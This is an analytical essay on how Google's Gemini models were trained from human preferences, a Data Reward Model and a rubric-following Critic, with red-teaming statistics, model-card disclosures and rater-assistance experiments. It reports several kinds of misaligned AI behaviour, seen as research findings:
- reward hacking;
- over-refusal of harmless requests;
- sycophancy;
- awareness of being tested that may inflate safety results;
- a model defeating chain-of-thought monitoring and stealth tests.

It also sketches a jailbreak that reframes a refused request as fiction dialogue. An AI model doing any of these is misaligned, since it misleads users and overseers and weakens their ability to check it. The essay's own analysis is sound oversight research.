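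Annotators manually checked each answer for factual accuracy. In the revised report, training aimed at factuality reduced the share of inaccurate answers from 6.7 to 3.8 per cent. The original report gave a fall from 7.9 to 3.4 per cent. Both results depend on annotators being able to establish what was true.

### What Gemma adds about the reward

In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma, a family of small open models based on the technology behind Gemini. *Gemma* (2024), its technical report, describes collecting pairs of preferences from human raters and training a reward function on them with the Bradley-Terry model, "similarly to Gemini". The phrase may refer to the human comparisons, the statistical model or both, but in each case it supports the view that Gemini's reward model learned to predict raters' choices.

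The Gemma Team also used a large, capable language model as an automatic rater. The rater compared answers from the model in training with answers from a baseline model, and the team used the results to adjust training settings and reduce reward hacking. A similar comparison helped the team choose its mixture of data for supervised fine-tuning. The team shuffled each pair of answers before showing them to the rater, and instructed the rater with techniques such as rubrics and constitutions to bring its judgements closer to human preferences.

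An automatic rater used this way affects training less directly than a reward model does, because developers use its ratings to decide how to train the model.

Suppose the average reward rises steadily throughout a training run, but the model's win rate against the baseline, as measured by the automatic rater, climbs from 50 to 60 per cent and then falls to 52. The developers might conclude that the model has begun to exploit flaws in the reward model. They could return to an earlier version or increase the penalty for moving away from the starting point. The model does not learn directly from the automatic rater's ratings, so it has less opportunity to find answers that exploit the rater's flaws.

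Some optimization pressure remains, because developers who try 20 settings and keep the one with the highest win rate may select for answers that the automatic rater scores too highly. But a choice among 20 options carries at most about 4.3 bits of information, far less than the scores from a whole reinforcement learning run. The more serious limitation is that the Gemma Team designed its language-model judges to agree with human preferences. The judges can expose answers that the reward model scores too highly and people would reject, but they are less likely to expose a mistake that people would also make.

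The Gemma report attributes only the reward function to Gemini, not the automatic rater. *Gemini* mentions automated evaluation models that imitate human preferences, which the team used to guide development and monitor performance after release. Their role is similar to the automatic rater's, but *Gemini* does not describe them as a source of the training reward.

### Evidence on Gemini 1.5

*LearnLM* (2024), by Google's LearnLM Team, describes how human preferences entered the post-training of a tutoring model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The team mixed teaching data directly into Gemini's own supervised fine-tuning, reward-model and reinforcement learning stages, so the basic sequence from Gemini 1.0 was still in use in late 2024. The version the team tested dates from November, and its training may already have differed from that of the first Gemini 1.5 models.

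Each conversation in the preference data began with a written instruction about how the tutor should behave. Raters labelled the model's replies by how closely they followed the instruction, and the team trained a reward model on the labels for individual turns. Some instructions, such as not revealing the answer to a problem, are easy to check, while others, such as keeping a motivating tone, require more judgment from the rater. The team found reinforcement learning significantly more effective than supervised fine-tuning at teaching the model to follow these instructions, because preferences often captured subtle differences in how the instructions were interpreted.

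The LearnLM Team gives much more information about the people who tested the model than about those who labelled the preference data. The testers had advanced degrees and at least two years' experience as tutors. One group played students and another assessed the resulting 2,360 conversations. The assessors preferred LearnLM to the original Gemini 1.5 Pro by an average of 13 per cent. In its account of training, the team calls the labellers "raters" and does not mention their qualifications or any AI help.

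According to *Gemma 2* (2024), Google DeepMind's report on the next Gemma family, Gemini 1.5 also used knowledge distillation, in which a smaller model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a larger one assigns to each possible next piece of text. Google had already used distillation for Nano, the smallest size of Gemini 1.0. A distilled model can pick up behaviour that the larger model learned from human feedback, as well as the larger model's mistakes.

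For Gemma 2, a larger model wrote most of the answers used in supervised fine-tuning, and the reward model was about ten times the size of the model being trained. By contrast, the inexpensive judges described in the April 2025 paper would typically be weaker than the model they judge. A developer can use a much larger judge for a small model, but can hardly do so for its most capable one. *Gemma 2* does not specify whether Gemini's reward models were also larger than the models they trained.

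In its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5, Google described advances in its post-training methods since it announced Gemini 1.5. It had put more computing power into reinforcement learning, made greater use of Gemini to control the quality of training data, and focused on verifiable rewards and rewards generated by models. Google may already have used some or all of these methods for Gemini 1.5.

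## Gemini 2.0 and 2.5: a reward model combined with a rubric-based critic

Raters still compared answers to train Gemini 2.5, but their preferences now determined only part of the reward. Another part came from a language model that graded answers by following written instructions. Google's June 2025 report on the 2.5 family, which also covers Gemini 2.0, describes the reward in more detail than any other Gemini report or model card.

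The report came out two months after the April 2025 paper and cites it once, in a passage about testing models for dangerous capabilities. The report's description of training does not mention the paper. Section 2.4 covers post-training in general, and section 5.3 covers safety training, including the reward.

### More reinforcement learning, with help from Gemini

Google gives no examples of how Gemini helped with quality control in supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. Gemini might have removed badly written answers, flagged comparisons in which a rater seemed to have misread the prompt, or done something else.

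The details matter because filtering can change what a reward model learns from the preference data. For example, suppose raters chose the shorter answer in 400 of 1,000 comparisons. If Gemini discards half of those 400 as mistakes and keeps everything else, the shorter answer wins 200 of the remaining 800, or 25 per cent instead of 40. The reward model would then learn a stronger preference for length than the raters had, even though people supplied every remaining label.

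Google gave reinforcement learning more computing power and changed the algorithm to keep longer runs stable. This let Gemini 2.5 learn from more varied and complex tasks, including some that took several steps and required tools. Reinforcement learning also taught the 2.5 models to "think", or produce a long stretch of reasoning before answering. All this makes the quality of the reward more important.

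Google does not define the "model-based generative rewards" that it emphasised alongside verifiable ones. A generative reward usually comes from a language model that writes an assessment of an answer, from which a program extracts a grade. A conventional reward model returns only a number. Writing an assessment lets the model check a long answer one requirement at a time before grading it, but takes more computing power because the model has to produce text for every answer it judges. Google does not say whether its own judges write out their reasoning.

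Google credits these changes, along with better data and new capabilities, for gains across its benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 122 points above Gemini 1.5 Pro on LMArena, a website where people vote between answers from different models. On the Elo scale, that gap corresponds to winning about 67 per cent of direct comparisons. Like raters' comparisons, though, these votes measure only which answers people prefer. The two models also differed in architecture and pre-training, and Google published no test that isolates the effect of the new rewards.

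### The Data Reward Model

Safety training for Gemini 2.5 began much as it had for Gemini 1.0, with supervised fine-tuning on revised answers to prompts that had led to harmful answers or needless refusals.

The next stage is reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback, which Google calls RL\*F. The asterisk is presumably a wildcard for the H in RLHF. The reward combines scores from a Data Reward Model (DRM), which is trained on human preferences, and a Critic, which is a prompted language model.

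Google trains the DRM on human feedback. It gathers prompts from conversations between people and models or between two models, aiming to cover its safety policies and the ways people use Gemini. It then generates answers with custom recipes meant to produce a representative sample of what the model might write. People give feedback on these answers, often by comparing several answers to the same prompt.

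Google says the DRM "amortizes" the human preference data. In accounting, to amortise a cost is to spread it over time. Google pays for a limited number of human judgements, then uses a model trained on them to score far more answers. Suppose, with invented prices, that 500,000 comparisons cost $2 each, or $1 million in total. If the DRM then scores 100 million answers, the human work costs one cent per answer, not counting the computing power to run the model.

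Learning a reward this way is most useful for qualities that developers cannot write as a formula. *PERL* (2024), a paper on making RLHF more efficient, gives safety as an example.

The reward model learns from raters' comparisons to score many answers that no rater saw, so a mistake in one comparison can affect many of those scores.

### The Critic

The Critic grades answers against pre-defined rubrics, which are lists of criteria with instructions for awarding marks. Google has not published these rubrics, but it lists the policies and aims behind its safety metrics. The policies cover six kinds of harmful content, including hate speech and medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus. Google also wants Gemini to refuse only if it cannot help without breaking a policy, and to do so respectfully, without assuming that the user means harm.

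A hypothetical rubric for questions about medicines might award up to four points for answering the question, four for agreeing with medical consensus and two for tone. A polite refusal contains no bad advice, so it scores 0 + 4 + 2 = 6. A correct answer that lectures the user scores 4 + 4 + 0 = 8. If the developers decide the model refuses too often, they can move two points from consensus to answering, which lowers the refusal's score to 4 and leaves the correct answer's score at 8.

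Google notes that Critics "do not require additional data" and that developers can revise the rubrics offline, which presumably means they can try a new rubric on stored answers before using it in training. To make the same change through the DRM, Google would need to collect new human comparisons and retrain it. But someone still has to establish that the revised rubric gives better grades, which requires an independent source of correct judgements.

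Google's Critic can be confused with two other kinds of model that have similar names. It produces a grade that goes into the reward, and nobody has to read that grade, so its relevance to amplified oversight depends on the quality of the judgements its grades stand in for. The critique models in the April 2025 paper point out possible mistakes to a human rater, who then decides. In reinforcement learning more generally, a "critic" is often a network that predicts how much reward a model will go on to earn.

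Google's report describes the Critic as a prompted model but doesn't identify it. A few months earlier, Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, wrote that Google built Gemini 2.0 with new reinforcement learning techniques "that use Gemini itself to critique its responses" (quoted in Thurrott's *Google Gemini 2.0 is Now Generally Available*). He added that this gave more accurate and targeted feedback and helped the model handle sensitive prompts. The Critic for Gemini 2.0 was therefore very probably a Gemini model, and the one for 2.5 may well have been too.

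Kavukcuoglu's claim of better feedback needs some qualification. In Google's own tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash broke the safety policies 12.7 per cent less often than Gemini 1.5 Flash on English text, but its score for helpfulness and following instructions fell by 13.2 per cent. Google acknowledged that the 2.0 models refused too many harmless requests, and made fixing this a priority for Gemini 2.5. The Critic's feedback did not prevent this problem, though it may not have caused it.

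Two other parts of the Gemini 2.5 report are evidence of how well Gemini can assess its own work, although neither tests the Critic. The more encouraging is the result on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 59.6 per cent of them in a single attempt, and 67.2 per cent when Google let it make several attempts and used Gemini's own judgement to rank them. Choosing attempts at random should not have raised the score, so Gemini's judgement must have contained some information about which programs were correct.

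In the other, less reassuring case, Joel Zhang, an independent developer, built a system in which Gemini 2.5 Pro played the video game Pokémon Blue. Every 25 turns, another prompted Gemini model read the same context and looked for errors such as hallucinations. The player still became fixated on false beliefs. For example, it spent many hours on an item that exists only in a later remake of the game. Google attributes fixations like this partly to the reviewing model. A reviewer that reads the same mistaken notes as the player can easily confirm them. The Critic need not read the same context as the model being trained, but two Gemini models may have learned the same false beliefs in pre-training.

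### Combining the two scores

Google says that the reward combines the DRM and the Critic, but not how. The simplest method is a weighted average:

reward = w × DRM score + (1 − w) × Critic score

where w is the DRM's share of the total weight. As an invented example, suppose response A gets 0.8 from the DRM and 0.3 from the Critic, perhaps because it is charming but breaks one of the rubric's rules. Response B gets 0.6 from the DRM and 0.7 from the Critic. The rewards are

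- A: 0.8w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.3 + 0.5w
- B: 0.6w + 0.7(1 − w) = 0.7 − 0.1w

A earns the higher reward only if 0.6w is greater than 0.4, so w must exceed two thirds. With equal weights, A gets 0.55 and B gets 0.65, and training favours B. If w is 0.8, A gets 0.70 and B gets 0.62, and training favours A. The raters' preferences and the rubric are the same in both cases.

Even a published value of w would not be enough, because the two scores may use different scales. If the DRM's scores in the example were twice as large, at 1.6 and 1.2, A and B would tie under equal weights. A reader would also need to know how Google puts the scores on a common scale before combining them.

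Google may not use an average. It could instead reject any answer with a Critic score below 0.5, in which case A loses no matter how much the raters like it. It could also use the Critic for some kinds of prompt and the DRM for others.

Combining the scores can make reward hacking harder when the DRM and the Critic have different weaknesses. For example, a rubric that penalizes padding can offset a DRM's bias toward long answers, but adding the scores does not correct a bias they share, such as overvaluing a confident tone. An outside group that tested an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro noted that reward hacking might still be possible, and classed it as a minor harm. Google does not connect this remark to any particular part of the reward.

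Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that explores several hypotheses in parallel, lists reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback (RL\*F) among its safety measures but doesn't explain it further. In automated tests, Deep Think had 16.3 per cent fewer safety violations on text than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its score for following instructions while remaining safe was 9.9 per cent lower. Deep Think also received other new kinds of reinforcement learning, so these differences may be unrelated to how Google weighted the reward. Still, both models were trained with RL\*F and balance caution and helpfulness differently, so knowing that a model was trained this way isn't enough to predict that balance.

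### Automated red teaming

Google had already done some automated red teaming for Gemini 1.0. In its Gemini 2.5 report, it describes the method as a game between a group of attackers and a target model. The attackers try to get an answer from the target that meets some objective, such as breaking a safety policy or failing to help the user. Model judges score the conversations, and the attackers use the scores as a reward to improve their attacks.

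The attackers are prompted Gemini models. They write in ordinary language and have no access to the target's internals, so their attacks are closer to what a real user might try. The judges are a mix of prompted and fine-tuned Gemini models. Google gives both the attackers and the judges policy guidelines, topics in the news and past incidents as starting material.

In an invented run, an attacker asks directly for dangerous medical advice. The target refuses, and the judge gives the attempt a low score. The attacker then asks for the same advice as dialogue in a novel, and the target supplies it. The judge gives this attempt a high score, so the attacker produces more requests of that kind. Google's developers can add the conversation to a test set or use the prompt to train the next version of Gemini.

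Experts write some of the judges' policies, and Gemini writes others, which people review before Google uses them. People therefore check the policies, but not necessarily the verdicts the judges reach with them. Google reports that the system can generate thousands of informative examples an hour in each area it covers, including safety, helpfulness, tone and neutrality. At 2,000 an hour, a person who spent one minute on each example would need more than 33 hours to read one hour's output.

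Google uses the judges' scores to reward the attackers, not the model it is training. The results still affect Gemini because Google turns the failures into training data and tests. Google does not say whether any of the red-team judges also serve as the Critic.

Google published these rates of failure under automated red teaming:

| Model | Helpfulness violations | Dangerous-content violations |
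|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8.9% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 24.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.5% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.6% | 26.9% |

Dangerous-content violations fell by 44 per cent from Gemini 1.5 Pro to 2.5 Pro, and helpfulness violations fell by 31 per cent. It is encouraging that both fell, because a model can easily reduce one by increasing the other. However, dangerous-content violations rose slightly from Gemini 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Flash.

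The rates do not measure how often Gemini gives dangerous answers in normal use, since the attackers were trying to provoke them. Google does not give the number of conversations or a margin of error, or say whether every model faced the same attacks or whether the attackers adapted to each model. If Google trained the later models on attacks that had succeeded in earlier rounds, part of the improvement may be limited to similar attacks.

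The figures also depend on how accurate the judges are. In a hypothetical case, an old model and a new one each give a dangerous answer in 400 of 1,000 conversations. The judge catches 90 per cent of the old model's violations, but only 60 per cent of the new model's, which are subtler. The reported rate falls from 36 to 24 per cent, although the new model is no safer. Google may have had good evidence that its judges were equally accurate for every model, but it did not publish any.

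Google staff did review by hand some answers that its other automated safety tests had flagged, and found that they were overwhelmingly either false positives or "not egregious". Google does not separate the two groups, so the rate of false positives is unknown. A review of flagged answers also can't find violations that the tests missed, and missed violations are the more worrying error in a judge that helps train a model.

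Results on Google's standard automated tests fit poorly with the red-team figures. Policy violations in English text fell by only 0.9 per cent between Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.5 Pro on the standard tests. These tests covered more kinds of harm and used different prompts, so the two results can both be correct. The results for helpfulness also differed. In red teaming, failures fell from 9.5 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 8.1 per cent for 2.0 Flash, but the standard test recorded the 13.2 per cent drop in helpfulness for 2.0 Flash. Google itself reported excessive refusals in the 2.0 models, which is consistent with the standard test, so at least in this case the red-team measure of helpfulness missed a problem that Google knew about.

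A team separate from the model's developers ran further safety tests with prompts that it kept from them. It found lower rates of policy violations for the 2.5 family than for the 1.5 and 2.0 families in most types of input and output, but Google did not publish the rates. Together, the results suggest that Gemini became safer on the content these tests covered. They do not show how much RL\*F contributed, because Google published no comparison with a model trained without the Critic.

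### Details missing from the account

The *Google Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, also found gaps in Google's descriptions of its data. It marks Google's methods of acquiring data, which include human annotation and data generated by models, as "Not disclosed". This was partly because Google used the words "for example", which left it unclear whether it had described all of its methods.

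Google revised the Gemini 2.5 report after June 2025 but left its account of RL\*F as it was. Neither version gives the following details.

1. Which model is the Critic. Kavukcuoglu's statement points to Gemini, but Google gives no version or size. It does not specify whether the Critic can search the web or consult a correct answer while grading. The report refers both to "a Critic" and to "Critics", so Google may have used several.
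2. How Google validated the Critic against people. There is no figure for how often its grades agree with those of raters or experts, and no error rate on questions with known answers. The manual review of flagged answers concerned safety tests, and Google does not describe a similar review of the Critic's grades.
3. How Google settles disagreements between the DRM and the Critic. A conflict between them could prompt a person to take a closer look, or it could disappear into an average.
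4. Whether raters had AI help when they compared answers. The description of the comparisons mentions only people. Google's statement that the model assisted with quality control in reward modelling is broad enough to include help for raters, but could equally refer to filtering the data afterwards. The clearest case of people and AI reviewing something together is in an appendix on tests for dangerous capabilities, where Google combined AI and manual reviews to look for faults in the test runs. Those reviews did not produce preference data.
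5. How much of the reward comes from each source. Section 5.3 names the DRM and the Critic, while section 2.4 emphasises verifiable and generative rewards, and Google does not explain how the two descriptions fit together. The Critic may be one of the generative rewards, and the DRM may matter a great deal in conversation and hardly at all in mathematics. Without the proportions, an outsider cannot work out how far raters' judgements still determined what Gemini 2.5 learned.

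## Gemini 3 to Gemini 4: what the model cards disclose

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, seven months after Shah and colleagues published their agenda. Google did not build the model by modifying an earlier one, so the agenda had more chance to influence its training than Gemini 2.5's. The model card describes Gemini 3 Pro's training in a few sentences spread over eight pages.

### The Gemini 3 Pro card

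Google DeepMind lists three kinds of post-training data: instruction-tuning data, reinforcement learning data and human-preference data. It says the reinforcement learning techniques could use data for multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving. Human preferences therefore still played some part, but Google DeepMind does not say in the model card how large that part was, who the raters were or what they saw.

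The card does not specify whether the theorem-proving data Google used involved proofs in a formal language, such as Lean, or in ordinary English. A program can check every step of a formal proof, which makes the reward verifiable, but a person or another model has to read a proof in English to judge it.

The card mentions reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback (RL\*F) once, in a list of six safety measures. It does not define the method, identify the critic, or mention the Data Reward Model or rubrics. Google listed the same six items in the same order in its answers about Gemini 2.5 Pro to Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), so it is unclear whether Google kept the method or only copied the list.

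Google reuses text from card to card. For example, a footnote in the Gemini 3 Pro card explains a change from earlier versions of "the 2.5 Flash-Lite model card". The item is therefore reasonable evidence that Google still used both human and critic feedback, but weak evidence that it produced or combined that feedback the way it did for Gemini 2.5.

The card is more informative about where the data came from. For Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, Google DeepMind described the post-training data as vetted instruction-tuning data, human preferences and examples of tool use. The Gemini 3 Pro card also lists public datasets, crawled web pages, licensed data, user data, data from Google's own workforce and synthetic data. Google claimed to give more information than before about the training dataset, distribution and intended uses, but made no such claim about the reward. The claim is clearly justified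 for the dataset.

The Gemini 3 Pro card describes the reward about as briefly as the earlier cards do, but a technical report supplemented those cards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash*, for example, refers readers to a section of that report for the improvements over Gemini 1.5. The cards for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro and the Flash models from 3.5 to 3.8 mention no technical report on Gemini 3, though Google may have published one.

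Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a form covering the Gemini 3 Pro family, including 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash, gives a little more detail on the synthetic data. Google generated this data with publicly available Gemini 3 models and may also have used fine-tuned versions of internal models. The data could include prompts, example answers or judgements of answers, but only the judgements would bear directly on oversight. The form has a section for synthetic data but none for ratings by people, so Google could complete it without describing its raters.

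### Later Gemini 3 cards

In the Gemini 3.1 Pro card of February 2026, Google DeepMind refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the training data and safety measures. The newer card links to the April 2025 paper only to explain a "safety buffer" in testing. Google sets alert thresholds below the capability levels that worry it. If a model stays under a threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the corresponding level.

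To find out what data Google used for Gemini 3.8 Flash, a reader has to go through six cards:

1. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), from September, refers to the card for 3.7 Flash.
2. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), from August, refers to the card for 3.6 Flash.
3. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), from July, refers to the card for 3.5 Flash.
4. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), from May, refers to the card for 3 Flash.
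5. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, from December 2025, refers to the card for 3 Pro.
6. The Gemini 3 Pro card has the description from November 2025.

That description cannot be complete for the newest models. Gemini 3 Pro has a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, while the cards for 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash give a cutoff of March 2026. Google DeepMind last updated the Gemini 3 Pro card on 18 November 2025, according to its index, so the newer models must have learned from some data that did not exist when Google wrote the description. Google says 3.7 Flash has algorithmic improvements to its "core reasoning foundation" but does not explain them. It could also have changed the reward without mentioning it.

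The references for safety measures are less consistent. Readers can get from the 3.5 and 3.6 Flash cards to the list containing RL\*F through the 3.1 Pro card. The 3.7 and 3.8 Flash cards have no section on training-time safety measures and no link to that list. Both models build on 3.6 Flash, so the omission does not mean that Google dropped the method.

The only new statement about safety training in the 3.6 Flash card is that Google trained the model to minimise refusals of beneficial requests. The card does not specify whether this training involved example answers, human preferences or a revised rubric. In Google's automated test, the rate of unjustified refusals was still 0.25 percentage points higher than for 3.5 Flash. That difference is too small to show that the training failed, and refusals could have increased because Google strengthened its safeguards against chemical, biological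 and cyber misuse at the same time.

These cards report most safety results as changes from an earlier model, without the underlying rates. Policy violations in languages other than English rose by 5.4 points between 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, which Google calls a slight regression. That would be a more than sixfold increase if the earlier rate was 1 per cent, but an increase of only about an eighth if it was 40 per cent. Unjustified refusals rose by between 0.25 and 1.1 points with each Flash release from 3.5 to 3.8. These increases cannot be reliably added together, because Google revises its tests and warns against comparing results across cards.

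For each of these models, Google manually reviewed the flagged answers and reached the same reassuring conclusion as for Gemini 2.5. It again gave no error rate for the automated tests.

### Gemini 4

thezvi summarises the training described in the Gemini 4 Argon card as the usual variety of data sources and "typical method types". By late 2026, typical methods included both human preferences and model judges, so this description does not settle whether Google still used RL\*F.

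thezvi found Argon's separate safety and security report frustrating because it often gave scores without enough explanation to interpret them. He also objected that Google compared Argon sometimes with 3.8 Flash and sometimes with 3.1 Pro, choosing whichever made Argon look better. His clearest example was sycophancy, the habit of flattering users that Shah and colleagues had linked to raters' preferences. Sycophancy scores with a consistent baseline would help outsiders judge whether Google was reducing it, though not whether it did so by correcting the ratings.

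Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon two weeks after Argon's general release. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reports Google's claim that Carbon has the same layers of protection as Argon, including model training, real-time defences against misuse and chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Such monitoring can help people oversee a model in use, but it does not show how Google judged answers during training. According to thezvi, Argon's reasoning is readable by default, but the model can often defeat the monitoring when it has an incentive to, though doing so somewhat reduces its performance on hard tasks.

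Google reports that Gemini 4 Neon, which replaced Argon in November, had a 99.2 per cent pass rate on an internal test of honesty in agents, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. That figure's meaning depends on who or what judged the agents' honesty.

### Frontier safety results

The cards also summarise tests of what the finished models can do, run under Google's Frontier Safety Framework. Two groups of these tests concern a model's ability to escape oversight. Situational awareness tests check whether a model can work out facts about itself and its surroundings, and stealth tests check whether it can act without detection. Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges.

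Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on situational awareness. In its Deep Think mode, it succeeded almost every time on three challenges that no other model had consistently solved. One of them, "oversight frequency", presumably requires the model to discover how often someone checks its work. Its results on the other challenges were inconsistent, so it remained below Google's alert threshold. Gemini 3.7 Flash could recognise a testing environment but could not get around its restrictions. thezvi reports that Argon was much more aware of being tested, and that evidence about how this affected its behaviour is conflicting.

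This awareness makes good safety results harder to interpret, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use. The results would then overstate how well training had worked. The summaries do not describe how Google supervised the training.

### Detail across the generations

The table compares Google's descriptions of training for Gemini 1.0, 2.5 and 3.

| | Gemini 1.0 report | Gemini 2.5 report | Gemini 3 series cards |
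|---|---|---|---|
| Reward sources | Reward models trained on human preferences | Data Reward Model and Critic; verifiable and model-generated rewards | "Human and critic feedback", without explanation |
| Role of raters | Compare answers and give feedback on single answers | Give feedback on sampled answers, often by comparing several | Human-preference data listed, but not how people produced it |
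| Role of model judges | Help choose example answers for fine-tuning | Grade answers against rubrics; score attacks in red teaming | A critic mentioned once, with no description of its role |
| Validation | Repeated evaluation of the reward model, without figures | No figures for the Critic; hand review of flagged safety-test answers | No account for the reward; hand review of flagged safety-test answers |

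Google DeepMind disclosed more detail about the reward from Gemini 1.0 to 2.5, then much less. Part of the drop comes from comparing long technical reports with short model cards. Still, readers can learn less about the reward from the Gemini 3 cards than from the Gemini 2.5 report.

### The dispute over the Gemini 2.5 Pro card

Google's policy of publishing one detailed report per model family had already drawn criticism. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro publicly available in late March 2025 without a model card. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Nolan and Kahn found that Google still had not published a card a week later.

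They compared the delay with three sets of voluntary commitments. At the White House in July 2023, Google had agreed to publish reports on major new models more powerful than the existing state of the art, covering safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on society and the results of adversarial testing. Google made related promises under a G7 code of conduct that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Seoul commitments allowed companies to withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive details out of proportion to the public benefit.

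The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card was six pages long and appeared about three weeks after the model. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quoted Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, who called the documentation "meager". He thought the missing test results suggested that Google had not finished its safety testing before release. He also said Google might have finished the testing but be withholding the results until the model was available to all users.

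Google said that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate". It said the model was still a preview and a fuller report would follow when the whole family was generally available. Google kept that promise for Gemini 2.5 by publishing a technical report on 17 June, but by then people had been using the preview for more than two months.

Bankston also worried that Google might stop publishing separate test results for fine-tuned versions of its models. Google has kept publishing safety results for the later Gemini 3 models, from 3.1 Pro to 3.8 Flash, although for some of them it inferred the frontier safety results largely from an earlier model. The Gemini 3 Pro card lists November 2025 as the date of both the model's release and the card's publication, a clear improvement on the delay that spring.

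The dispute was mainly about safety tests and when Google published them. The White House list does not require a company to explain its reward model or describe its raters, so Google could have met every item on time without disclosing the information needed to compare its training with the April 2025 paper.

### Stanford's assessment

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index asks about training more directly. The December 2025 edition assessed Google on Gemini 2.5 Pro, giving one point or none for each indicator. The Stanford CRFM entry includes these scores on post-training and human labour:

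| Indicator | Score |
|---|---:|
| Main sources of new human-generated data | 0 |
| Instructions given to the people producing it | 0 |
| Their pay, location and labour protections | 0 |
| Sources of synthetic data | 1 |
| Purpose of synthetic data | 1 |
| Stages of model development | 1 |
| Objective of each stage | 1 |

Google scored zero on the three indicators about people. It declined to name its sources of human data, arguing that detailed information could help attackers infer or manipulate the training data. This is a reasonable argument for not naming annotation vendors, since an attacker might try to infiltrate one, but it is a weaker reason to withhold whether raters see an AI-written critique before they choose an answer.

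When Stanford asked what instructions Google gave its data workers, Google replied that its guidelines call for giving them verified instructions, but it did not supply the instructions. Of all the indicators in the table, this one comes closest to testing for amplified oversight, because instructions to raters would probably mention any AI help and explain how to use it. Stanford also asked for details on pay for the people who worked on this model, including the countries where at least a quarter of them were located. Google pointed to a general policy of paying above the local living wage.

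Google could earn the points for post-training without identifying the Critic or giving its share of the reward. It earned the point for development stages by naming three stages, which were data filtering and pre-training, supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning from human feedback. It earned the point for objectives by explaining that the later stages align the model with its policies and desired behaviour. Google did abbreviate the combined method as "RLHF/RLCF", which supports reading the asterisk in RL\*F as either human or critic feedback.

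Google also scored 0 on the indicator for how it acquires data. The Gemini 3 Pro card, published a month before that edition of the index, gives more detail on this. The sources it lists closely match Stanford's categories, which include public datasets, crawling, licensed data, product data and model-generated data. The card still omits the instructions given to raters and details of their pay and location.

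## Helping human raters check facts

Google has not published the instructions it gives to Gemini's raters, but Google DeepMind's Rater Assist team has published experiments in which raters get help from an AI system. Sophie Bridgers said in her talk *Scalable Oversight* (2024) that the team aimed to find situations where people and AI rate answers better together than either does alone.

The team had built an assistant that searched the web and wrote a fact-checking report for the rater. Bridgers said they started with facts because factual errors were already a realistic safety problem, people found them hard to catch, and the right answer was less a matter of opinion than in most rating work. She also said the raters were weaker fact-checkers than the assistant, which was weaker than human experts, so the researchers could see how far its help moved raters towards expert level. She had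 no results to present that July. Her main worry was that the help might raise raters' average accuracy while making them worse on the items the assistant got wrong.

In a blog post that December, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues distinguished rater assistance, in which the rater sees the AI's output, from hybridisation, in which human and AI ratings stay separate until the developer combines them. For hybridisation, they predicted whether the person or the AI was more likely to be right about each item.

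### The fact-checking task

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested both methods in *Human-AI Complementarity* (October 2025). They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024, when the app was still called Bard. A typical example is the claim that phosphorus and nitrogen "act as fertilizers for algae". Raters saw the user's prompt and the whole answer but judged only the one sentence, because reliable labels for whole answers were harder to collect.

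The correct labels came from people with special training in fact-checking. Three of them marked each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the majority decided its label. The researchers dropped any sentence that at least one of the three thought needed no checking. They reviewed some labels by hand and found them very accurate, but they give no error rate.

The raters in the experiments had no such training. The team recruited them through Prolific, a website that finds participants for online studies, and screened them only for general competence. The raters could look things up online and could label a sentence disputed or unsupported as well as inaccurate. The researchers counted all three labels as "inaccurate" and counted "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer.

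The team built the AI rater by fine-tuning a pre-trained Gemini 1.5 Pro model on fact-checks written by people. The model splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, quotes relevant passages, explains what they imply for each claim and gives a verdict. The team ran it 50 times on every sentence and discarded the outputs that failed an automatic format check, which left an average of about 33. The majority verdict became the AI's rating, and the share of outputs with that verdict became its confidence. For example, if 24 of 33 outputs have the verdict "accurate", the rating is "accurate" with a confidence of 73 per cent.

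### Routing by confidence

Made-up numbers show how such a confidence score can help. Suppose an AI rater is confident about 70 per cent of claims and right on 95 per cent of those, while people are right on 80 per cent of the rest. If the developer accepts the AI's confident ratings and sends everything else to people, the accuracy is

0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 80% = 66.5% + 24% = 90.5%

Whether that is an improvement depends on how the AI would have done on the claims it passed on. If it would have got 60 per cent of them right, it scores 84.5 per cent alone, and routing adds six points. In general,

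gain over the AI alone = share sent to people × (people's accuracy on that share − the AI's accuracy on that share)

The gain disappears if people also get only 60 per cent of the hard claims right, or if the AI's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy. In the second case, the AI would be right on 84.5 per cent of the claims it passes on, so people who are right 80 per cent of the time would lower overall accuracy to about 83 per cent. Even when routing works, nobody checks the claims on which the AI is confidently wrong. These make up 3.5 per cent of all claims in this example, so perfect human ratings could raise accuracy no higher than 96.5 per cent.

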